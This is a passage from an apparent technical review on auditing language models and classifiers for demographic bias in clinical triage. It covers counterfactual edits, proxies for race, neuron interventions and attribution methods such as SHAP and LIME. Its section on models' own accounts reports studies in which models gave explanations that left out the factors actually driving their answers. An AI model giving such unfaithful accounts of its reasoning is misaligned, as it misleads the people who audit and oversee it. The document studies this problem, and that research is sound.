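In the October study of stigmatising details, adding race caused no consistent harm, but a change counted as harmful only if the patient who later deteriorated lost priority. A label that makes a patient look slightly more urgent would not do that, so this result and the previous finding can both be true.

Studies disagree on how a patient's sex affects the urgency level that models assign. Lee and colleagues found that some models gave women more urgent levels, whereas *EQUITRIAGE* and Wong found models that gave women less urgent ones. The studies used different models and different complaints. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the tendency to give women less urgent levels was strongest for chest pain, and Wong chose a headache with a well-known link to young women. An average over all complaints can hide such effects, or reverse their sign if the other cases show the opposite pattern. Auditors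 should therefore report results for each complaint before an overall figure.

Much of the variation in effect size comes from how clearly the rest of the text indicates the answer. Race barely affected the labels for explicit police reports, and the heading had no effect on the diagnosis of clear anorexia. But identity words strongly affected the output of the toxicity classifier that Garg and colleagues tested when comments were short and contained little else. The effect measured on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another, even for the same model.

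The five triage studies are also not fully independent, because they all used records from Beth Israel. Lee et al. and Zhang used the same small public sample of about 200 visits. *Disparity Laundering* and *EQUITRIAGE* used the full database from which that sample was drawn, and the October study took some of its records from the hospital. Any peculiarity in the hospital's notes, such as an unusual way of describing complaints, could affect all five studies in the same way.

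## What a shift reveals about the decision process

Suppose an audit of the triage model has passed every test so far. Changing "man" to "woman" lowers the probability of ESI level 2 by 0.09 on average, the reverse swap raises it, and matched paraphrases have no such effect. The analyst can then claim that, on notes like those tested, the edit changes this model's output by about that much, though readers often take the result to mean more.

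The shift does not show how the model computed its answer. One model might discount every symptom a woman reports, while another might have learned a narrow rule about women with chest pain. If all the test notes concern chest pain, both models can produce the same shifts.

The shift also does not show why training produced the dependence. The model may be repeating associations from its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which examines how demographic descriptors shift the probabilities of a language model trained on hospital notes, argues that such models learn the assumptions built into clinical language. The dependence could also come from a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning on nurses' past decisions, and the shift would look the same. The analyst would have to examine the training data to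 tell these sources apart.

The shift may also differ on other kinds of input. In *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, an audit of only patients under 45 would have suggested the wrong direction for Gemini's flips among patients 65 and over.

### When a zero shift misleads

A shift of zero is even easier to misread. For example, a classifier might estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month as 0.9 if the note contains either "no fixed address" or "staying in a shelter", and as 0.2 otherwise.

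| Phrases in the note | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 0.9 |
| Only "no fixed address" | 0.9 |
| Only "staying in a shelter" | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Take a note with both phrases. Removing "no fixed address" changes nothing, and neither does removing "staying in a shelter". An analyst who tests one phrase at a time will conclude that the classifier ignores housing, although removing both phrases lowers the risk by 0.7. (Shapley values, which average over such combinations, would credit each phrase with half of the 0.7.)

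Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024) gives a standard example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If we remove one throw at a time, the bottle still breaks, so we would conclude that neither throw broke it. Mueller mainly discusses the internal components of neural networks, but the same reasoning applies to phrases in a note.

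One of Mueller's remedies is to add possible causes as well as remove them. Adding either phrase to a note with neither raises the risk by 0.7, so a single edit reveals the dependence. But additions can also miss a dependence. If the classifier raised the risk only when both phrases were present, adding one of them to a note with neither would change nothing, while removing one from a note with both would lower the risk by 0.7. Analysts should therefore test both additions and removals.

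Analysts should also edit combinations of cues, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because keeping or removing each of ten phrases gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of each note. It takes fewer tests to remove related phrases together, such as all those about housing, and to test them separately only if the output changes.

Real classifiers may seldom be this extreme. Mueller acknowledges that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks often add up, so each has a measurable effect. Even then, most of the effect can be hidden when it is measured in probabilities. Suppose each phrase adds 3.58 to the log-odds, starting from a risk of 0.2. One phrase then gives a risk of 0.90, and both give 0.997. Removing a phrase from a note with both lowers the risk by only 0.10, but removing it from a note with no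 other housing phrase lowers the risk by 0.70. The two changes are the same size in log-odds. Measuring the change in log-odds therefore reveals this partial redundancy, but it cannot reveal the redundancy in the either-or classifier, whose output does not change at all when one phrase is removed.

Partial redundancy occurs in practice. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) tests a small sentiment model with different completions of "this movie is". In "horribly bad", the two words have a largely redundant negative effect, so deleting only one would understate that word's influence. In "not bad", the words have a positive effect together, although the model treats each alone as negative.

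### Proxies left in the text

A swap can also give a shift of zero because the model relies on cues that the edit leaves in place, such as the arrival by ambulance that Zhang discussed. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information about race remains in nursing notes after all explicit mentions of it are removed. The study used notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients from one hospital in Boston and one in New York.

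Their best model could still tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An AUC of 0.83 means that the model correctly ranks a random pair of one Black and one White patient 83% of the time. Some of the clues were medical conditions, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others, such as "bruising" and "reddened", are harder to justify. These words predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses were missing these signs on darker skin. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC was still 0.73.

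Human reviewers are unlikely to notice such clues. Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten of the notes each, and the physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. They said they were guessing for about three quarters of their answers. A clinician who checks a swapped note can therefore confirm that it reads naturally, but cannot rule out that it contains traces of the original race.

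The researchers then simulated the harm by assigning an invented condition to half of a balanced group of patients and making the recorded treatment decisions less favourable to Black patients who had it. A model trained on these decisions and the redacted notes learned part of the bias. The gap was 30 percentage points in the training data and nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations. The model's vocabulary did not contain the removed race words, so inserting "Black" or "White" into a note would have produced a shift of zero.

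Stigmatising language could have a similar effect in current models. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), all nine frontier models tested tended towards less intensive care when a note contained such language. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research that found such language more often in notes about Black patients. Swapping the race label leaves this wording in place, so it estimates at most the label's direct effect. An auditor should therefore also edit the suspected proxies and compare the model's outputs on real notes from both groups.

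### One shift, several mechanisms

Several explanations may fit a clearly nonzero shift equally well. The model might lower the probability of level 2 for the woman with chest tightness because it has learned a stereotype that women exaggerate pain. It might instead be using a medical base rate, since heart attacks are less common among 58-year-old women than among men that age. Or it might be reacting to the word "woman", which could be rarer than "female" or "F" in the notes it was trained on.

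These explanations make different predictions about further edits:

| Further edit | Stereotype about pain | Medical base rate | Reaction to wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write "F" and "M" for "woman" and "man" | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift changes |
| Have a paramedic, not the patient, describe the symptoms | Shift shrinks | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| Choose a complaint with dangerous causes that are more common in women | Shift remains | Shift reverses | Shift remains |

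The predictions are this clear only if a single mechanism causes the shift. If several contribute, the shift could shrink a little after each edit. The further edits also change the wording, so they need their own control edits. Even so, a few such tests can rule out an explanation that would otherwise seem natural.

In Wong's headache case, the gap between men and women disappeared at age 65, as expected if base rates explain the gap, because the diagnosis mainly affects younger women. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports sex biases that were stable within each model but differed between models. Models that had learned the same medical statistics should be biased in roughly the same direction, so base rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation for these differences.

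Removing an attribute can reveal a different mechanism than swapping it does. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a question about a bake sale where a low-income man asks for help with the measurements and a rich man checks the oven. When asked who is "generally incompetent", the models almost always replied that the answer was undetermined.

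When the researchers removed the labels describing the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The labels had apparently made the models more cautious, probably because of safety training. When the researchers instead swapped the labels, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. This suggests a social bias, although not the stereotypical one, and an audit that only removed the labels would have missed it.

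### Testing an explanation on new edits

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, turned this kind of follow-up into an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
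3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function named "randomNum", whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Renaming the parameters did not change what the code did, so the original names had misled the model.

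Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the outcome of new edits. They call this a behavioural claim and distinguish it from claims about internal computation or training data. This is also a good standard for triage audits, because an explanation that fits only the swaps it was based on has not yet been tested. An analyst who believes that a model discounts women's reports of pain should predict what will happen when a paramedic describes the symptoms, and write that prediction down before running the edit.

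In a second example, one further edit to the prompt distinguished between two explanations. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The model might have picked xqc because he is a famous streamer, or because the name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default to a meaningless name eliminated the behaviour, so the model had been copying the default.

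The researchers also tested whether looking inside the model helps to predict such results. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The test edits had either changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text:

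| Information available to the predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of the tools. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

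A model's internals may still help explain its behaviour. The predictor could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment. The researchers also chose behaviours that a clean edit could explain, which may be the cases where reading the transcript works best. A triage audit should run the edit whenever possible, because it gives a direct answer that the predictor could not predict any better with these tools than from the text.

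CHIVE itself would need some adjustment for this purpose, because it looks for much larger changes than the triage model's shift of −0.09.

### Intervening inside the model

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, changed activations in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to study how the models process cues about race. Their clinical data came from hospital notes that either state a patient's race or suggest it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin.

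They first trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts race from a model's activations. For each group c, the probe gives a direction w_c in the space of activations. They then looked for neurons in the last four layers that push the activations in that direction, using the score

(w_c · v_j) / (‖w_c‖ ‖v_j‖),

where v_j is what neuron j adds to the model's running computation. The score is 1 if the neuron pushes exactly in the direction of w_c and 0 if it pushes at a right angle to it. From the highest-scoring neurons, the researchers kept those associated with words that fit the group. Stated races led them to neurons for words such as "Asian" and "African", and indirect cues to neurons for words such as "Moscow" and "Vietnam", with some overlap.

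To test whether the models use these neurons, Hu and colleagues asked each model to guess a patient's race from indirect cues alone. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then set the relevant neurons to strongly negative values. Changing the neurons found using stated races eliminated the original wrong label in all three models. At the mildest setting, Qwen then gave the correct answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Changing the neurons found using indirect cues worked less well and left some of the original errors.

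In Llama, the neurons for indirect Asian cues were more active than those for the stated label, yet changing them had less effect on the answer. A neuron can therefore be active without having much influence. Telling activity from influence requires an intervention, which may help explain why the activation-reading tools failed to improve predictions in the CHIVE tests.

If a model processes a stated race and a proxy for race partly through different neurons, an audit that only swaps "White" and "Black" may leave some of the relevant pathways untested. The results don't show that this happens in triage, because the models were guessing race rather than making medical decisions.

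The task also limits what the intervention can show, because the researchers selected neurons that promote words such as "Asian", and "Asian" was one of the possible answers. Forcing those neurons to negative values may have stopped the model from producing the word without changing how it interpreted the cues. The intervention was also so drastic that, at the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer gave a usable category.

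A triage classifier would allow a more informative test because it predicts a triage level rather than a race. The analyst could use *activation patching*, which Mueller describes as a typical method of causal interpretability. They would run the classifier on the woman's note but replace the activations of selected neurons with those from the man's note. If this raised the probability of level 2 from 0.43 to 0.50, those neurons would appear to account for most of the shift of −0.09.

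Patching has the same weakness as removing one phrase at a time, since other neurons may compensate when the analyst changes the selected ones. Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have survived if it had never moved. Similarly, the word "woman" may change a neuron's activation, and that neuron may affect the triage level, without the word having any overall effect on the level.

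### The model's own account

Asking a model to explain its answer takes far less work than either kind of experiment, but the explanation can leave out factors that influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues show this with an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

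To measure such omissions, they calculate two numbers for each concept C in a question x. The first is its causal effect,

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ),

where Y is the model's answer and c′ runs over the alternative values of the concept. This is a probability-shift analysis with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as its measure. The other number, EE, is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. The explanations count as faithful to the extent that CE and EE are correlated across concepts.

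On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question described a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. These models are now old, and the estimates are uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude's correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

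The score can also penalise a truthful explanation. If the shelter classifier also produced an explanation, that explanation might correctly cite both housing phrases. Removing either phrase alone would have no effect, so the method would count both citations as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts are a problem and suggest changing several concepts at once.

Another approach is to ask a model which change would have led to a different answer, and then make that change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. One task was to predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers ran the models on all 1,936 combinations of these values, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

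When the models were free to propose any change, they usually flipped their prediction by changing far more than necessary. In the heart-disease task, o3 always succeeded, but it moved to the highest or lowest available values in 34% of cases. A patient learns little from hearing that extreme values would have changed the result. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models usually changed too little to flip it. In a similar task about income, the average share of proposed changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Every model found the smallest change in less than a third of cases on every task.

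Such a test should take place in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models often contradicted their own proposed changes, and that the results changed considerably when the earlier conversation remained visible. In the maths and income tasks, leaving it visible made the models more likely to give the answer their changes were meant to produce. An analyst who does the same may therefore overestimate how well a model understands its own decisions.

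Larger models seem to be better at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify the key evidence first produced smaller edits that matched human judgments better, but fewer of them changed the model's answer. Explanations can therefore become more convincing to people even as they describe the model less accurately.

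The most favourable evidence comes from a later study by some of the researchers behind the decision-boundary experiments. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Other models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without seeing the explanation for the first. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

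gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, it closes 0.06 of the 0.20 gap to perfect accuracy, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, however, it swerved into the men.

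Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer. They take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, the other learned to predict the effects of edits just as well as the model itself. The studies used different tasks, and the disagreement is unresolved.

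An auditor can best use a model's explanation, whatever its source, to choose the next edit. Suppose the triage model's explanation for the woman's level 3 is her normal pulse. The auditor can raise the pulse and see whether the level changes, and can also check the man's note, which has the same normal pulse. If he still gets level 2, the pulse cannot explain why she was given lower priority.

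## Comparison with attribution methods

*Attribution methods*, such as the widely used LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give each word or feature of an input a score for its contribution to one prediction. These scores can also suggest what to edit next, but they do not predict what would happen if an attribute changed.

### How the methods compute their scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a classifier near one text with a simpler model. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, runs each shortened version through the classifier, and fits a linear model g that predicts the output from the words that remain. It chooses g to minimise

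Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here f is the probability of one class, x the original text, z a shortened version, and z′ a list of ones and zeros recording which words z kept. D measures the distance between x and z. Versions with few deletions get the most weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. A word's score is its coefficient in g. LIME gives only a few words a nonzero score to keep the explanation readable.

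SHAP uses *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Imagine revealing the features of a case to the classifier one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is revealed:

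φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between this prediction and the expected output when no features are known. Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores with this property and two others: missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

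An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^M sets, which for a 40-word note is about a trillion. Kernel SHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, instead samples some of the sets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each set of s features by

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

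Integrated Gradients works inside the network. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x⁰, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and add up how strongly the output responds to each number along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x⁰_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂x_i dα.

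A word's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires a gradient, so an analyst cannot use the method on a commercial model that exposes only its answers.

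### What the baseline does

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both explain a prediction relative to a baseline, and changing the baseline can change the score greatly. The triage classifier gives ESI level 2 a probability of 0.52 for the man and 0.43 for the woman. Suppose that deleting the word for the patient's sex gives 0.42, and that the word's effect does not depend on the rest of the note. With deletion as the baseline, "woman" gets a Shapley value of +0.01. An auditor who sees only this value might conclude that the patient's sex hardly matters, although changing "man" to "woman" lowers the probability by 0.09. To find that difference, the auditor would also need the Shapley value of "man" in the other note, which is +0.10.

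If the man's note is used as the baseline for the woman's, only one word differs between baseline and input. Revealing any other word changes nothing, so "woman" gets the whole difference of 0.43 − 0.52 = −0.09. Integrated Gradients gives the same total, by completeness. An attribute swap is therefore a special case of attribution in which the baseline differs from the input in only one attribute. The analyst does not need an attribution method for this case, because two runs of the classifier give the answer.

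Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, make the baseline explicit. They ask language models for the probability of an event such as a stroke and compute Shapley values in log-odds against a reference person. The score for "age 79" measures the effect of being 79 instead of the reference age of 40. For data in tables, they fill in missing factors from the reference person because a model may overestimate someone's risk just because a factor is marked "unknown".

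Text has no obvious equivalent of a missing value. Deleting words at random often leaves ungrammatical sentences, which the classifier may handle differently from real notes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an input whose embeddings are all zero does not correspond to any text, but they found that it worked well as a baseline.

SHAP's definition of v(S) causes a separate problem for audits of discrimination. In the original version, v(S) is the average output over cases that share the known features, so a feature can earn a score by being correlated with another one. Suppose a model gives patients who arrive by ambulance a priority score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, and ignores race. Half the patients are White, and 80% of White patients but only 20% of the others arrive by ambulance. For a White patient who came by ambulance, the average output is 0.50 before anything is known,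 0.74 once race is known, and 0.90 once the means of arrival is known. The Shapley value of race is then

½ (0.74 − 0.50) + ½ (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.12,

even though swapping the race label would change nothing. Many implementations avoid this by filling in the unknown features independently of the known ones, which creates unrealistic combinations instead. An auditor who reports a SHAP value for race should say which version produced it.

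### What the scores cost

An attribute swap takes two runs of the classifier when the analyst can read the probabilities directly, and about a dozen with several control edits. Attribution takes many more because it covers every feature. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME ran a classifier 5,000 times to explain one prediction. That took under three seconds on a laptop, but the classifier was a random forest, not a large language model.

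AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, worked out the cost for language models that estimated whether borrowers would repay. Each loan had 21 features. They used a version of SHAP that samples T random orders of the M features and fills in the hidden ones from B typical borrowers, which takes about

T (M + 1) B = 4 × 22 × 5 = 440

runs per loan. They estimate that Kernel SHAP would have taken about 2,205. At the prices that Chen and colleagues reported for short questions, 440 runs cost about $4.57 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.06 with GPT-6 Luna. If the analyst had to estimate each probability from 30 sampled answers, 440 runs would become 13,200.

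Grouping words reduces computation because there are fewer features to score. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses the grammar of a sentence to divide it into phrases that can be removed while leaving the sentence grammatical. In "intense pain in the neck", for example, "in" and "neck" have to be kept or removed together. Grouping words this way also produces more natural texts.

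### Two redundant phrases

Attribution and single edits can disagree when either of two phrases is enough for the classifier to predict high risk. If a note contains both "no fixed address" and "staying in a shelter", removing one leaves the predicted risk at 0.9, even though an attribution method can assign importance to both.

To find the Shapley values, start from a note with neither phrase. If "no fixed address" comes first, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.9, and "staying in a shelter" then adds nothing. In the opposite order, "staying in a shelter" gets the whole 0.7. Each phrase therefore scores

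½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35.

Integrated Gradients needs a smooth version of the classifier, such as 0.2 + 0.7(a + b − ab), where a and b each run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present). The derivative with respect to a is 0.7(1 − α) at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the full note, and it averages 0.35 over the path. It is zero at the full note, where removing one phrase also leaves the output unchanged.

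The right number depends on its use. A hospital that wants to divide the extra risk of 0.7 between the two phrases in the note can reasonably report 0.35 for each. For a nurse who wants to know whether leaving out one phrase would change the patient's predicted risk, the right number is 0. For an auditor checking whether housing influences the classifier at all, 0.35 is less misleading than 0, but removing both phrases is a better test.

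A Shapley value of 0.35 also does not determine how much a single edit changes the risk. If the classifier instead requires both phrases, whichever is added second gets credit for the whole 0.7, so each phrase again averages 0.35. But removing either one now lowers the risk by 0.7.

| For a note with both phrases | Either phrase is enough | Both phrases are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change after removing one phrase | 0 | −0.7 |
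| Change after removing both | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Shapley value of each phrase | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients score of each phrase | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| LIME score of each phrase | 0.14 | 0.56 |

LIME gives the two classifiers different scores because it gives more weight to texts close to the original. The scores in the table assume weights of 1 for the full note, 0.5 for each note missing one phrase and 0.1 for the note missing both. With equal weights, LIME would also give 0.35 in every case. Its scores therefore depend on a setting that is independent of the classifier.

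### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two conditions. Such a method is *complete* if, for every model f, input x and baseline distribution μ,

Σ_j Φ_j(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E_μ[f(X)],

where Φ_j is the score of feature j. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), the score of feature j is the score it would get from f_j alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

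The theorem concerns what happens when one feature changes a little, for example whether the model's output would rise or fall. Suppose someone sees only the attribution scores and has to decide whether a model depends on a feature near x. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly reporting a dependence, and specificity the probability of correctly reporting none, each for the least favourable model. Then for any rule that person could follow,

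specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, which already reaches this limit. For example, someone who ignored the scores and reported a dependence at random 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Imagine two models that estimate the risk of a heart attack from age alone. Both give a 58-year-old a risk of 0.50, and both average 0.40 over the baseline population, but near age 58 the risk rises with age in one model and falls in the other. Completeness requires the score for age to be 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 in both, so one cannot tell from the score whether a 59-year-old would get a higher risk. In general, one can choose any behaviour near 58 and still get any desired score by adjusting the model at other ages, which changes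 the average. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because age must receive the same score in a model that uses only age, whatever other features are present.

The theorem assumes a model class rich enough to make such adjustments, which even moderately sized neural networks are. It also assumes continuous inputs and a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. Words are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values, and a word in a triage note has thousands of possible replacements. The theorem does not apply when the baseline is the swapped note, because completeness then gives the exact shift.

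A worst-case result leaves open whether the scores work for models that people train in practice. The evidence is discouraging, although none of it comes from language models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether the scores could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

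Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. If a model's output can change at most L times as fast as its input, n random queries detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the change more than 90% of the time. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000, so direct querying becomes expensive when the analyst does not know where to look. An attribute swap is a direct query of the cheapest kind, because it compares only two values of one attribute.

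### Benchmarks

To compare explanation methods, researchers need to know the true effect of a change in the text. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues had people edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as food quality, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. They ran each pair through a sentiment classifier and measured how far each method's estimate was from the actual shift. The best method overall was a crude baseline that estimated the shift as the difference between the classifier's predictions for the original review and for another real review with the desired combination of aspects. ConceptSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores concepts instead of words, did worse, partly because its input did not include the direction of the concept change. The classifiers were BERT, GPT-2 and others of that generation, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

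Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) then did better on the same reviews by having a language model write the edited texts (*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*). They also proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank the effects of two concepts correctly on average, while a method based only on observed data can get the order wrong if there is a hidden common cause. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the right average prediction, which an analyst with real notes cannot check.

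A newer benchmark reversed the result for language-model edits. Toker and colleagues built three datasets: interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, forum posts for detecting a disease, and personal statements for screening job applicants. For each text, a causal model chose values such as gender, education and experience, and GPT-4o wrote a text to match. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one value, updated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same narrative outline and author profile. They used these texts to explain the predictions of three models fine-tuned on the data (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5-1.5B) and two that were only prompted (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o).

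The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and actual effects on single texts. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two changes raised a class's probability more. The last column shows how well a method ranked the concepts by overall importance.

| Method | Error | Order score | Overall ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar real text, found with a fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
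| Similar real text, found by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Real text with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Similar real text, found with sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Similar real text, found with a model not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's activations | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
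| ConceptSHAP | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |

The researchers tested ConceptSHAP only on the open models, and erasure only on the open models and the disease data. ConceptSHAP's ranking was worse than a random order would give on average. Counterfactuals written by a language model ranked the effects on individual texts about as well as guessing.

The second result may not carry over to most audits that have a language model edit their notes, because those audits are meant to measure direct effects and the benchmark measures a total effect. In the benchmark, changing an applicant's gender also changes their education and experience by amounts fixed in the researchers' equations, and a language model editing the text has no access to those amounts. Toker and colleagues similarly attribute the reversal to the fact that language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard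 in the restaurant reviews. A test of direct effects, with education and experience held fixed, might well favour edited texts again.

The best method also had an advantage on some models. It finds similar texts with a fine-tuned encoder, and its error was only 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa-v3, which is also a fine-tuned encoder. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for counterfactuals written by a language model.

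A more basic limitation is that both benchmarks use a counterfactual shift, f(x′) − f(x), as ground truth. A method that estimates this shift directly is therefore likely to score higher than one that divides a prediction among its features. The benchmarks are good evidence against using concept attribution to predict the effect of a change, but they do not show that it fails at its own task of dividing up a prediction.

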